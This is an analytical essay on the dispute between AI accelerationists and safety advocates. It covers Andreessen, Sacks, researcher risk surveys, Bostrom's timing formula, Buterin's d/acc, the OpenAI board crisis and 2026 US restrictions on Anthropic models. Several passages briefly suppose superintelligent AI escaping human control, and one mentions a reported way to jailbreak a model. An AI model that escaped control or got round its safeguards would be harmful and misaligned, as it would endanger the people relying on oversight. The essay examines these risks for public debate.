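As proof of the doomers' extremism, Andreessen wrote that they were proposing measures "all the way up to military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". He had in mind the article in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, Yudkowsky wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

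Andreessen therefore reported the airstrikes accurately, but he was misleading about nuclear war. Yudkowsky had written that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange". He explained on 31 March, more than two months before Andreessen's essay, that he meant the risk that the other country would retaliate, and that he still opposed using nuclear weapons first. Andreessen nonetheless inserted "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI" into the Wikipedia definition.

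Andreessen also said the doomers were "calling for physical violence". Yudkowsky had already rejected that description, arguing that all law rests on force and that a state's lawful force differs from a private attack. The distinction is important, but it doesn't apply well to a strike on a country that never signed the agreement, because that country has broken no promise. Yudkowsky admitted that such a strike would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. Critics can reasonably call the proposal reckless.

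But it was not the common position of people worried about AI. Yudkowsky had refused to sign the letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. Effective altruists argued about his article in the public comments under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. One, who was "genuinely frightened" of advanced AI, called the plan "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the chance of doom below 20%. Others thought he was just being honest about what enforcement would take. Religious sects also have internal disputes, so this disagreement doesn't refute the cult charge, but it is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's picture of followers who have whipped themselves into a shared frenzy.

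### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House "AI czar", made the bootlegger charge against Anthropic. He wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that rules meant to restrain an industry come to serve its established firms. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

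He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, Clark had described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", nearly the opposite of Andreessen's view. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the accusation, and *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes a wider split among technology investors.

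Andreessen granted that his Baptists were sincere, but Sacks went further and treated the fear itself as a business strategy. Sacks's complaint about start-ups is a separate issue, and settling it would mean looking at what the state laws require and how much they cost small firms.

### Alexander's reply and the survey of researchers

By October 2026 AI companies were suggesting that the industry coordinate to slow down. Cynics said the companies were trying to advertise how powerful their products were, distract people from present harms, or get their competitors banned. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, called all these stories "clearly false". He argued that independent experts are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be stupid.

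Alexander cites a 62-page record of a discussion in October 2013 in which Amodei, Yudkowsky and others debated how to reduce the risk from superintelligence. Amodei did not work in the technology industry then, and Anthropic would not exist for another eight years, so he cannot have been protecting its market share. Alexander also lists people who gave up money or position to issue warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. It is hard to see him as a bootlegger, but someone who believed the cult charge could answer that cult members also make sacrifices.

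Alexander cites a 2024 survey to show that the worry extends beyond the companies. It covered 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI leads to human extinction or a comparably lasting and drastic loss of human power. About 72% wanted safety research prioritized more.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey series, explains its design in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She describes the 2023 round, which she says was very similar to the others. Her team wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading publication venues. They offered payment and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about extinction would not be especially likely to reply. About 15% (2,778 people) took part. The team randomly assigned them different versions of the extinction question to see whether the wording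 changed the answers.

In 2023 the median answer was 5% for most versions of the question and 10% for one. For the most general version, which 1,321 people answered, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. If over half did so in 2024, the median that year was at least 10%.

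Most people invited to take the survey did not reply, and those who did may have been more worried than those who didn't. As a check, Grace notes that respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This also counts against the cult charge, since people who have thought little about a subject are unlikely to be devoted to it. In a survey before a public event at Harvard on AI risk, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The surveys differed in date and wording, but self-selection probably explains part of the gap.

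Other limits are harder to remove. The question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so the answers don't show how many researchers expect extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to that framing, and reports critics' concern that speculation about the future draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Researchers who are good at building AI also may not be good at forecasting what it will do, and Grace says people should treat the numbers as rough estimates. The survey is good evidence that many researchers outside the companies take the risk seriously, but poor evidence that the true risk is 10%.

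Alexander's evidence therefore counters the claim that the warnings are insincere, at least as a general account of who gives them and why, but not the claim that the resulting rules would favour big firms. Some of it even fits the second claim. He quotes Amodei in 2017 hoping that AI laboratories could be made to cooperate instead of racing, which is good evidence that Amodei meant what he said later. But an agreement among leading firms to slow down also limits competition, even if the firms are as sincere as Yandle's Baptists were. Judging such an agreement would require knowing whether it held back the leaders as much as their rivals, and whether a newcomer could still enter the market.

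## The Techno-Optimist Manifesto and the claim that slowing AI costs lives

On 16 October 2023 Andreessen extended his defence of AI to technology in general in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which he published on his firm's website. It consists of about 5,200 words of short declarations and uses the phrase "We believe" 113 times. He adds the moral claim that slowing AI down kills people, but says little new about how AI works.

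### Growth and its enemies

Andreessen argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations are shrinking in developed countries and resources have limits, which leaves technology. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates, and concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic". This is a good case for technology on the whole. But an average over past inventions includes both the polio vaccine and leaded petrol, so it can't show that a particular invention is worth having.

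Andreessen calls markets and technology combined the techno-capital machine, a phrase he credits to Nick Land. As people specialise and trade, prices fall, and buyers spend what they save, creating demand for new products. He believes this process "never ends, but instead spirals continuously upward". Fortune (2023) pointed out that he left out centuries of market crashes.

Near the end, Andreessen lists his enemies. He says society has suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" for six decades, under names that include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "trust and safety", the work of keeping fraud and abuse off online platforms. Like the word "decel", this list lumps together people with different concerns. Someone who removes scams from a website need not oppose economic growth or worry about extinction. Techdirt's *New Year's Message* (2023), by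 a fellow optimist about technology, objected that Andreessen was treating anyone who looked for better approaches as an enemy of progress.

Andreessen says that his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas", yet he also writes that they suffer from "a witches' brew of resentment, bitterness, and rage" that makes them hold mistaken values. This is gentler than calling them a cult, but it still isn't an argument against their views. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) described most of the text as a statement of faith in technology and said he "jumps the shark" near the end.

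### The Precautionary Principle

The manifesto's enemies include the Precautionary Principle, a rule that people do use to make decisions. Under it, governments should restrain an activity that may cause grave harm without waiting for proof. Andreessen calls the principle "deeply immoral" and says it would have prevented almost all progress since the discovery of fire. He also says its inventors wanted to stop nuclear power, but this is doubtful because scholars usually trace it to West German environmental policy in the 1970s, where air pollution was a central concern.

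Nuclear power still supports Andreessen's argument. Countries that turned away from it often burned more coal, and the smoke killed people. Refusing a technology can also cause grave harm, so a strict version of the precautionary principle forbids both building a reactor and not building it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this objection for years. Milder versions avoid the problem because they require only that governments not wait for full proof before taking cost-effective measures.

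Andreessen's own rule about AI has the same fault as the strict version. He rejects slowing AI because it may cause grave harm, before anyone has shown how many lives AI would save. Reactors also differ from the systems doomers fear. Engineers learned from Chernobyl and built safer reactors, but if AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it.

### Is delay a form of murder?

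"We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," Andreessen writes, and he calls deaths that undeveloped AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He assumes that AI will save many lives, that slowing its development will delay this, and that failing to save someone is like killing them.

Few doomers would dispute that AI could save many lives. Andreessen mentions deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, and AI that speeds up medical research could prevent many more, though nobody knows how many or how soon.

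It is less clear that slowing AI would delay these benefits. A second Fortune (2023) article asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a deceleration of AI in science and medicine. The pause letter of March 2023 would have let hospitals keep using their existing tools. Andreessen could fairly reply that the more powerful systems may be the ones that find the cures. But a year's pause would not always delay treatment by a year. If promising drugs are already waiting for clinical trials, finding more of them sooner saves few people at first.

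The comparison with murder is the weakest part of Andreessen's argument. Most people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. Andreessen could answer that a government that bans a cure is actively stopping a rescue, like someone who holds back a lifeguard, and that this is worse than not helping. But stopping a rescue can be justified when it endangers others. Police may stop an ambulance from driving through a crowd, and doomers think that hurrying AI endangers everyone. Murder also requires an intention to kill. And if Andreessen blames people who slow AI for the deaths that follow, he must equally blame people who rush it for any deaths that haste causes.

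Setting aside the word "murder", it is reasonable to ask how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to justify the deaths it allowed. As an illustration, suppose mature AI would prevent a tenth of the about 60 million deaths that occur each year. A year's delay would then lead to 6 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Extinction would kill all 8 billion people now alive, so lowering its probability by 0.075 percentage points would save 6 million lives on average (8 billion × 0.00075), enough to offset the deaths from the delay. Someone who puts the risk at 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, would need to believe only that an extra year could lower it to 4.925%.

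If AI could prevent every death, the break-even point would rise to 0.75 percentage points. Counting future generations would make it much lower. For someone who puts the total risk below 0.075%, no delay could be worthwhile, because there isn't enough risk to remove. Andreessen's claim therefore holds only if the risk is tiny to begin with or delay barely reduces it, and both conditions are in dispute.

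### Bostrom's calculation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to spread the fear of AI catastrophe with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He has since made a much more careful case for speed than Andreessen's. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he objects to comparing building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. He thinks it is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since 170,000 people already die every day.

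He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, he supposes, it could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that launching it kills everyone. Launching now gives people more expected years than never launching if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

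Hardly anyone has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety work steadily lowers the risk. The best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ − m₁)⁻¹(m₀ + r)]

Here p is the initial risk, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before (1/40) and after (1/1,400) a successful launch. If t is zero or negative, launching at once is best. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives no delay for an initial risk of 5%, about eight months for 20%, and a little over nine years for 50%.

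These results depend heavily on the death rate. A constant rate of 1 in 40 implies 200 million deaths among 8 billion people in the first year, more than three times the real number, because most people alive are decades away from the ages at which death is common. With the real rate of about 0.75%, the formula gives a delay of about eleven years for a starting risk of 20%, instead of eight months. The true delay would be somewhat shorter, since the death rate will rise as today's population ages. For a starting risk of 5%, launching at once would still be best, because that risk would fall by only about half a point in the first year, less than the 0.75 points needed to justify waiting when AI could prevent nearly every death.

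Bostrom adds that caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, while expecting a much better life after launch shortens it. He also argues that safety research will speed up sharply once developers have the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, it is best to pause at that point for months or a few years, and in some it is best to hurry beforehand. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He therefore supports Andreessen's point that delay leads to deaths, but not the claim that any deceleration is wrong.

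The calculation covers only the interests of people alive now. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he warned that a full answer would have to include other important factors. His earlier work had shown that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. In a reply on his blog, Olle Häggström classed the paper as accelerationism, which he called "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Leaving out future people is a serious limitation, but not an absurd one, since governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now.

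### How a pause could fail

Accelerationists can also argue that a real pause would improve safety less than an ideal one. If researchers have to work with powerful systems to learn how to make them safe, an early pause wastes time. Bostrom largely agrees, and adds that people who had lived through a pointless early pause might refuse a useful one later. This is a good reason to delay a pause, but it doesn't rule one out.

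Another answer is that a pause would give China the lead. Andreessen writes in the manifesto that technologically weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals". If China carried on during an American pause, the pause might not improve safety. But Chinese laboratories would then also develop many of the cures, so the pause would cause fewer deaths. The China argument is strong on who will hold power, but it fits poorly with the argument that a pause would cause many deaths.

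A pause could also become permanent. Bostrom takes this risk seriously, especially if a worldwide ban left nowhere for development to continue, and the long stagnation of nuclear power in some countries makes it easy to imagine. In the illustrative calculation, if a one-year pause had a 1% chance of lasting 50 years, the expected delay would be about a year and a half, and the break-even point would rise from 0.075 to about 0.11 points. A 50% chance would raise it to about 1.9 points, a much harder test, so anyone who proposes a pause should say how it would end.

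### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replied to the manifesto in November 2023 with a 10,000-word essay, "My techno-optimism" (Fortune, 2023). He agrees with much of Andreessen's argument. He thinks delaying technology in general by a decade would be extremely harmful, and that regulators are too slow to approve medicines because people notice deaths from a bad trial more than deaths from waiting.

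But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead in the right direction. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. Solar panels became cheap after decades of worry about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments to fund research. Both are good counterexamples to the idea that the techno-capital machine needs no steering.

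Buterin calls his position d/acc, where the "d" stands mainly for defensive but also for decentralised and democratic. He wants developers to prioritise technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as fast vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure computer chips and tools that warn people about scams. This would reduce some dangers without anyone having to decide who may build AI. Andreessen also wants AI used for defence, but he expects defensive uses to come from building everything quickly.

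Whether d/acc would work against superintelligence is less clear, as Buterin acknowledges. People dealt with smog after it had done harm, but they could not respond after an extinction. He also doesn't trust rival AIs to keep one another in check. Ethereum's developers had to work deliberately to cut one program's share of the network from over 70% to under 45%, and he expects a balance between superintelligent machines to be even less stable.

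In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) went further, discussing legal liability for AI and then a global "soft pause" button for industrial-scale computing hardware. He evidently still counted as an accelerationist, since the summary of a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, his 2026 debate with Verdon, described him as wanting to accelerate "more carefully".

### Who the machines work for

Andreessen put Verdon's and bayeslord's Twitter accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, at the top of his list of "patron saints". 404 Media noted that he also echoed their picture of a battle between good accelerationists and evil "decels". But he disagrees with them about the future of humanity. E/acc's founders expect non-biological successors, while Andreessen calls people "the apex predator" and writes that they will always be the masters of technology and that "all the machines work for us".

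Preventable deaths are a reason to speed up AI only if each person's death is a loss in itself. By Verdon's energy measure of progress, a civilisation of machines that had replaced humanity could do as well as a human one, so he would have to add the value of human lives as a separate premise. Andreessen already accepts that premise, but he also needs the machines to keep working for people once they are much more capable, and he gives no argument that they will.

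Buterin shares Andreessen's attachment to humanity but doubts that people could stay in charge of machines far smarter than they are. He asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and suspects they could talk the child into signing a paper freeing them. He would prefer people to merge with computers gradually, first through brain implants and perhaps eventually by copying their minds into software. Humans would then still have a part in the future, but they would be more like the successors Verdon expects than the masters Andreessen describes.

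## The quarrel online, from Verdon's unmasking to the backlash of 2026

Andreessen wrote essays, but most of the quarrel took place in short posts on Twitter, which became X in July 2023. He and Garry Tan, the head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their profiles. Verdon and bayeslord hosted live audio chats, whose audience grew from fewer than ten listeners to as many as 10,000 by December 2023, according to The Free Press. The movement also had a flag, a merchandise shop and a logo of an exponential curve, which an OpenAI employee drew.

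The word "decel" appealed to people who had little interest in AI. The New Atlantis describes the archetypal decel in the technology world as a Big Tech employee who chases promotions instead of building anything. Someone tired of office bureaucracy, or of a decade of criticism of the industry, could enjoy the insult without having a view on whether AI might cause human extinction. In an informal Twitter poll, e/acc supporters split roughly evenly between left and right.

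The musician Grimes told e/acc's founders in March 2023 that they were "freaking people out" and prompting nonprofits to press for regulation. In October the columnist Ezra Klein called this style of politics "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice" (Mollman, 2023, *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*). He thought that contempt for the rest of society would turn people against growth. Neither could show that memes cause regulation, but Grimes was right to warn that powerful people were watching. In December the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, rejected "effective acceleration" in a speech as too dangerous for AI.

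In September 2023 the entrepreneur Liron Shapira, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, debated Verdon, bayeslord and others at length on X. In Doom Debates' *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025), he summarised their view as a rule that accelerating technology is always best, with no exception for superintelligence. This is an opponent's summary, but the two sides did disagree about whether AI is like earlier technologies.

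### The fight over OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave. By the following Tuesday, Altman had his job back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

Accelerationists blamed doomers for Sam Altman's firing before anyone outside OpenAI knew the reason for it. *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) collected their posts from that weekend. Andreessen wrote "E/acc!" and shared a thread that told "doomer people" they had wasted their chance on a "ridiculous stunt". Verdon, still posting as Beff Jezos, described the effective altruists' plan as "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." and advised founders to choose boards friendly to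 e/acc. David Sacks wanted founders and investors with "skin in the game" to replace the directors, and the nonprofit to become an ordinary company.

They had some grounds for suspicion. According to The Free Press, two of the directors who removed Altman supported effective altruism, and OpenAI's founders had chosen a nonprofit partly because they feared what a profit-seeking monopoly might do with AI. But in March 2024 OpenAI published the findings of WilmerHale, a law firm that had investigated his removal. WilmerHale blamed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, and found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

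The findings do not quite settle the matter. OpenAI published them while announcing that Altman would stay, and in June 2025 Fortune (2025) still wrote that the first explanations had concerned his communication with the board, particularly about AI safety. But a director could distrust what Altman said about safety without wanting to slow AI down, and neither account supports Verdon's story of a planned infiltration.

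A source also told The Free Press that nearly all the employees who threatened to quit had an e/acc outlook. But many of them stood to lose money from a planned share sale if the company fell apart, so their threat is poor evidence of what they believed about AI.

### Forbes names Verdon

On 1 December 2023, two weeks after Altman's dismissal, Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Verdon. The National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver compared recordings of the two voices, and its analysis supported the match. Verdon gave the magazine an interview, and the next day he posted a photograph of himself under his real name.

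Forbes said naming Verdon was in the public interest and described him as the leader of a movement "sweeping Silicon Valley". Mike Solana, in the newsletter Pirate Wires (2023), called this doxxing, because the magazine had published a man's legal name against his wishes. He pointed out that Verdon had an early-stage start-up and about 50,000 followers, and asked why anyone would consider the leader of a "meme community" dangerous enough to expose. He thought the magazine's real targets were Tan and Andreessen.

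Verdon held little power himself, as Solana rightly said, but he had more influence than his follower count suggests, since Andreessen had listed him first among the manifesto's "patron saints" six weeks earlier. Verdon was also building AI hardware, and Tan was one of his investors. He argued anonymously for AI to grow as fast as possible, so his readers could not know that he stood to profit. That is a good reason to publish his name, although losing his anonymity did harm him.

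The unmasking did no obvious harm to Verdon's company, Extropic, which announced $14.1 million in funding that month. Verdon began to defend his views on podcasts under his own name.

### Verdon against Leahy

In early 2024 Verdon debated Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, for nearly three hours on Machine Learning Street Talk. The moderator mostly stayed out of it, and Leahy spent much of the first two hours questioning Verdon about the foundations of e/acc, including the gap between what nature favours and what people ought to want. Verdon briefly conceded that growth and free energy were not his only ultimate values. This was a large concession, because the e/acc notes treat almost everything else as a means to capturing energy.

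Leahy said that he and Verdon had similar pictures of how the world works. They disagreed mainly about competition. Leahy thought a society had to set and enforce limits on it, including in AI. Verdon trusted competition more than he trusted the institutions that would set the limits.

Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* also discusses whether designs for an F-16 fighter jet should be open source. Someone can support open-source software in general and still want to keep some designs secret. Whether an advanced AI model should be kept secret too depends largely on whether releasing it helps defenders more than attackers. Verdon and Leahy discussed that next, but the answer could differ from one danger to another. For example, a company can repair its software within days of learning about a flaw, but a population may wait months for a vaccine.

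Leahy also said that the limits on competition ultimately rest on the state's use of force. Verdon objected to the wording at the time but did not treat it as a threat. Later, on Twitter, he accused Leahy of calling for violence, much as Andreessen had accused Yudkowsky. Some people in AI safety worried that their own side was also beginning to treat the dispute as a culture war, and would stop correcting allies' bad arguments.

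### Money and elections

In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz published a "Little Tech" agenda, which presented start-ups as victims of policies that suit large companies. That July Andreessen and his partner, Ben Horowitz, endorsed Donald Trump, who had promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. Among other things, the order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. It did not ban any model, but Horowitz compared Biden's approach to outlawing cars because someone might one day build one that goes 500 miles an hour and can't be controlled. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

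In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new super PAC, Leading the Future, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* described it as a $100 million effort. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress, whose RAISE Act required new AI safety standards. Bores said his opponents "sound terrified", and the attack brought his campaign welcome attention.

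Guardrails Alliance's *Who's behind it*, a page from a campaign against the super PAC, puts the PAC's funding at over $125 million, including more than $75 million from Andreessen and his firm. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* blames the safety community for part of the industry's political success. It argues that safety researchers preferred to work quietly because they feared publicity would start a race, and that this left a vacuum for lobbyists to fill.

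### The restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the administration that Andreessen and Horowitz had supported restricted AI more abruptly than Biden's had. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen staff. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

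Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic said the government had given no specific details of its security concern. According to The Star's *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), the company understood that officials believed there was a way to "jailbreak" a model, or get round its safeguards. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reported that Dean Ball, who had contributed to the administration's own AI plan, warned people to expect to have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models.

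Two weeks later the government partly relented. It let more than 100 trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, while OpenAI, at the government's request, gave its new GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners (ChinaTechNews, *US Allows Release of Anthropic's AI Model Amid National Security Concerns*, 2026). By 1 July the White House had cleared both Anthropic models after a cybersecurity review (Ticong, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*, 2026).

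The government's stated reason was national security, not the risk of extinction. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) describes the order as part of a growing dispute between Anthropic and the administration, but that dispute would not explain the limits on OpenAI.

The episode closely fits the e/acc notes' complaint about central control. A few officials, without explaining in detail, had caused a company to withdraw a technology from everyone overnight. Verdon could have used it to support his case for spreading computing power widely, but when he mentioned Anthropic's trouble with the administration to Hsu in July, he used it as an example of people helping to create the danger they fear.

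On 29 June, Techdirt's editor, Mike Masnick, accused Andreessen and Horowitz of hypocrisy. He wrote that they had denounced Biden for supposedly holding back powerful models, but that there were "crickets" from them now that Trump was actually doing so. He concluded that they had never cared about the policy and had wanted access to power. He quoted them complaining in 2024 that Biden would not meet them, and describing a three-hour dinner with Trump, who they said had confirmed his AI policy to them.

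The comparison of policies is fair, because Horowitz's story about outlawing cars fits the June order much better than it fits Biden's reporting rules. But Horowitz also said in 2024 that "when things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them". He could argue that a known way around a model's safeguards was such a case, whereas Biden regulated dangers that did not yet exist. He would then have to accept that some AI models are dangerous enough to restrict.

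Masnick's conclusion about motives is less well supported. People often seek access to politicians because they care about policy, and Andreessen and Horowitz may have objected in private. They had also been publicly silent for only seventeen days. Still, after campaigning so loudly against much milder rules, they should have explained publicly why they tolerated these.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in the second week of September 2026. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly: "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

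Dozens of members of Congress called for action, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. The backlash began almost as quickly. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reported that a researcher named Parker Thayer called the posts the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". Elon Musk replied that someone had been preparing this "psy op" for a long time.

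Thayer had found that well-known doomers shared Coxon's posts within minutes. He connected them to two funding networks, one giving away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the other partly funded by Skype founder Jaan Tallinn. Both men also own stakes in Anthropic. Sacks had complained about doomer "propaganda money" a year earlier, and Fortune (2025) reported in November 2025 that this money came largely from effective altruists.

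The funding and the conflict of interest are both real. Someone who pays for warnings about AI and owns part of an AI company could gain from rules that only established companies can afford. Moskovitz and Tallinn would say that they invested to help steer a more responsible company. But how quickly people shared the resignation is weak evidence of coordination, because those who have warned about AI for years would share such news at once whether or not anyone asked them to. To show that the operation was organised, Thayer would need evidence that they planned it beforehand.

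Thayer's fear that Democrats would "regulate AI into oblivion" is also hard to reconcile with another accusation in the backlash, that the warnings were meant to protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. A ban on superintelligence would stop both companies from building what their investors are paying for. Licensing rules might well protect them, but Coxon attacked both by name, which suggests the aim was not to promote them. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president was funding a super PAC that fought state regulation.

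### Who was behind the backlash?

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston turned the accusation back on the accusers. He founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that criticises AI companies, so he too has a side in this dispute. With the help of AI tools, he searched for keywords on X, collected more than 10,000 posts, and picked out dozens of accounts that had promoted the attacks. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and targeting METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

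All nine had circulated before and rose sharply after Coxon's resignation and an essay by Dario Amodei on pacing the development of advanced AI. Johnston found that much of the activity came from accounts tied to Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, other political groups opposed to regulation, and the White House. He also found heavy posting from people with no known industry ties, and from a few on the left who dismiss the fear of AI as industry hype.

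This is good evidence that people with money at stake helped spread the attacks. It is weaker evidence that they coordinated, for much the same reason that Thayer's is. By Johnston's count, Coxon's posts drew 173 million views, and critics of AI safety would post more after an event that large whether or not anyone organised them. Johnston also chose the accounts because they had promoted the attacks, so we can't tell from his sample what share of all critics had industry ties. Messages assigning lines of attack, or payments for particular posts, would be much stronger evidence of coordination.

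Johnston concedes the campaigners' best point, which is that many well-funded groups are trying to warn the public about AI and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. The same scepticism applies equally to the campaigners.

The accusations also don't divide people neatly into two camps. Musk, who called the response to Coxon a psy op, was among the company leaders who endorsed finding ways to pace AI development, according to Johnston. Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX", Johnston reports, although his administration had restricted two companies' models three months earlier. Those positions are compatible if the danger lies only in what hostile people might do with AI. Coxon, however, was warning that the companies might build a system nobody could control.
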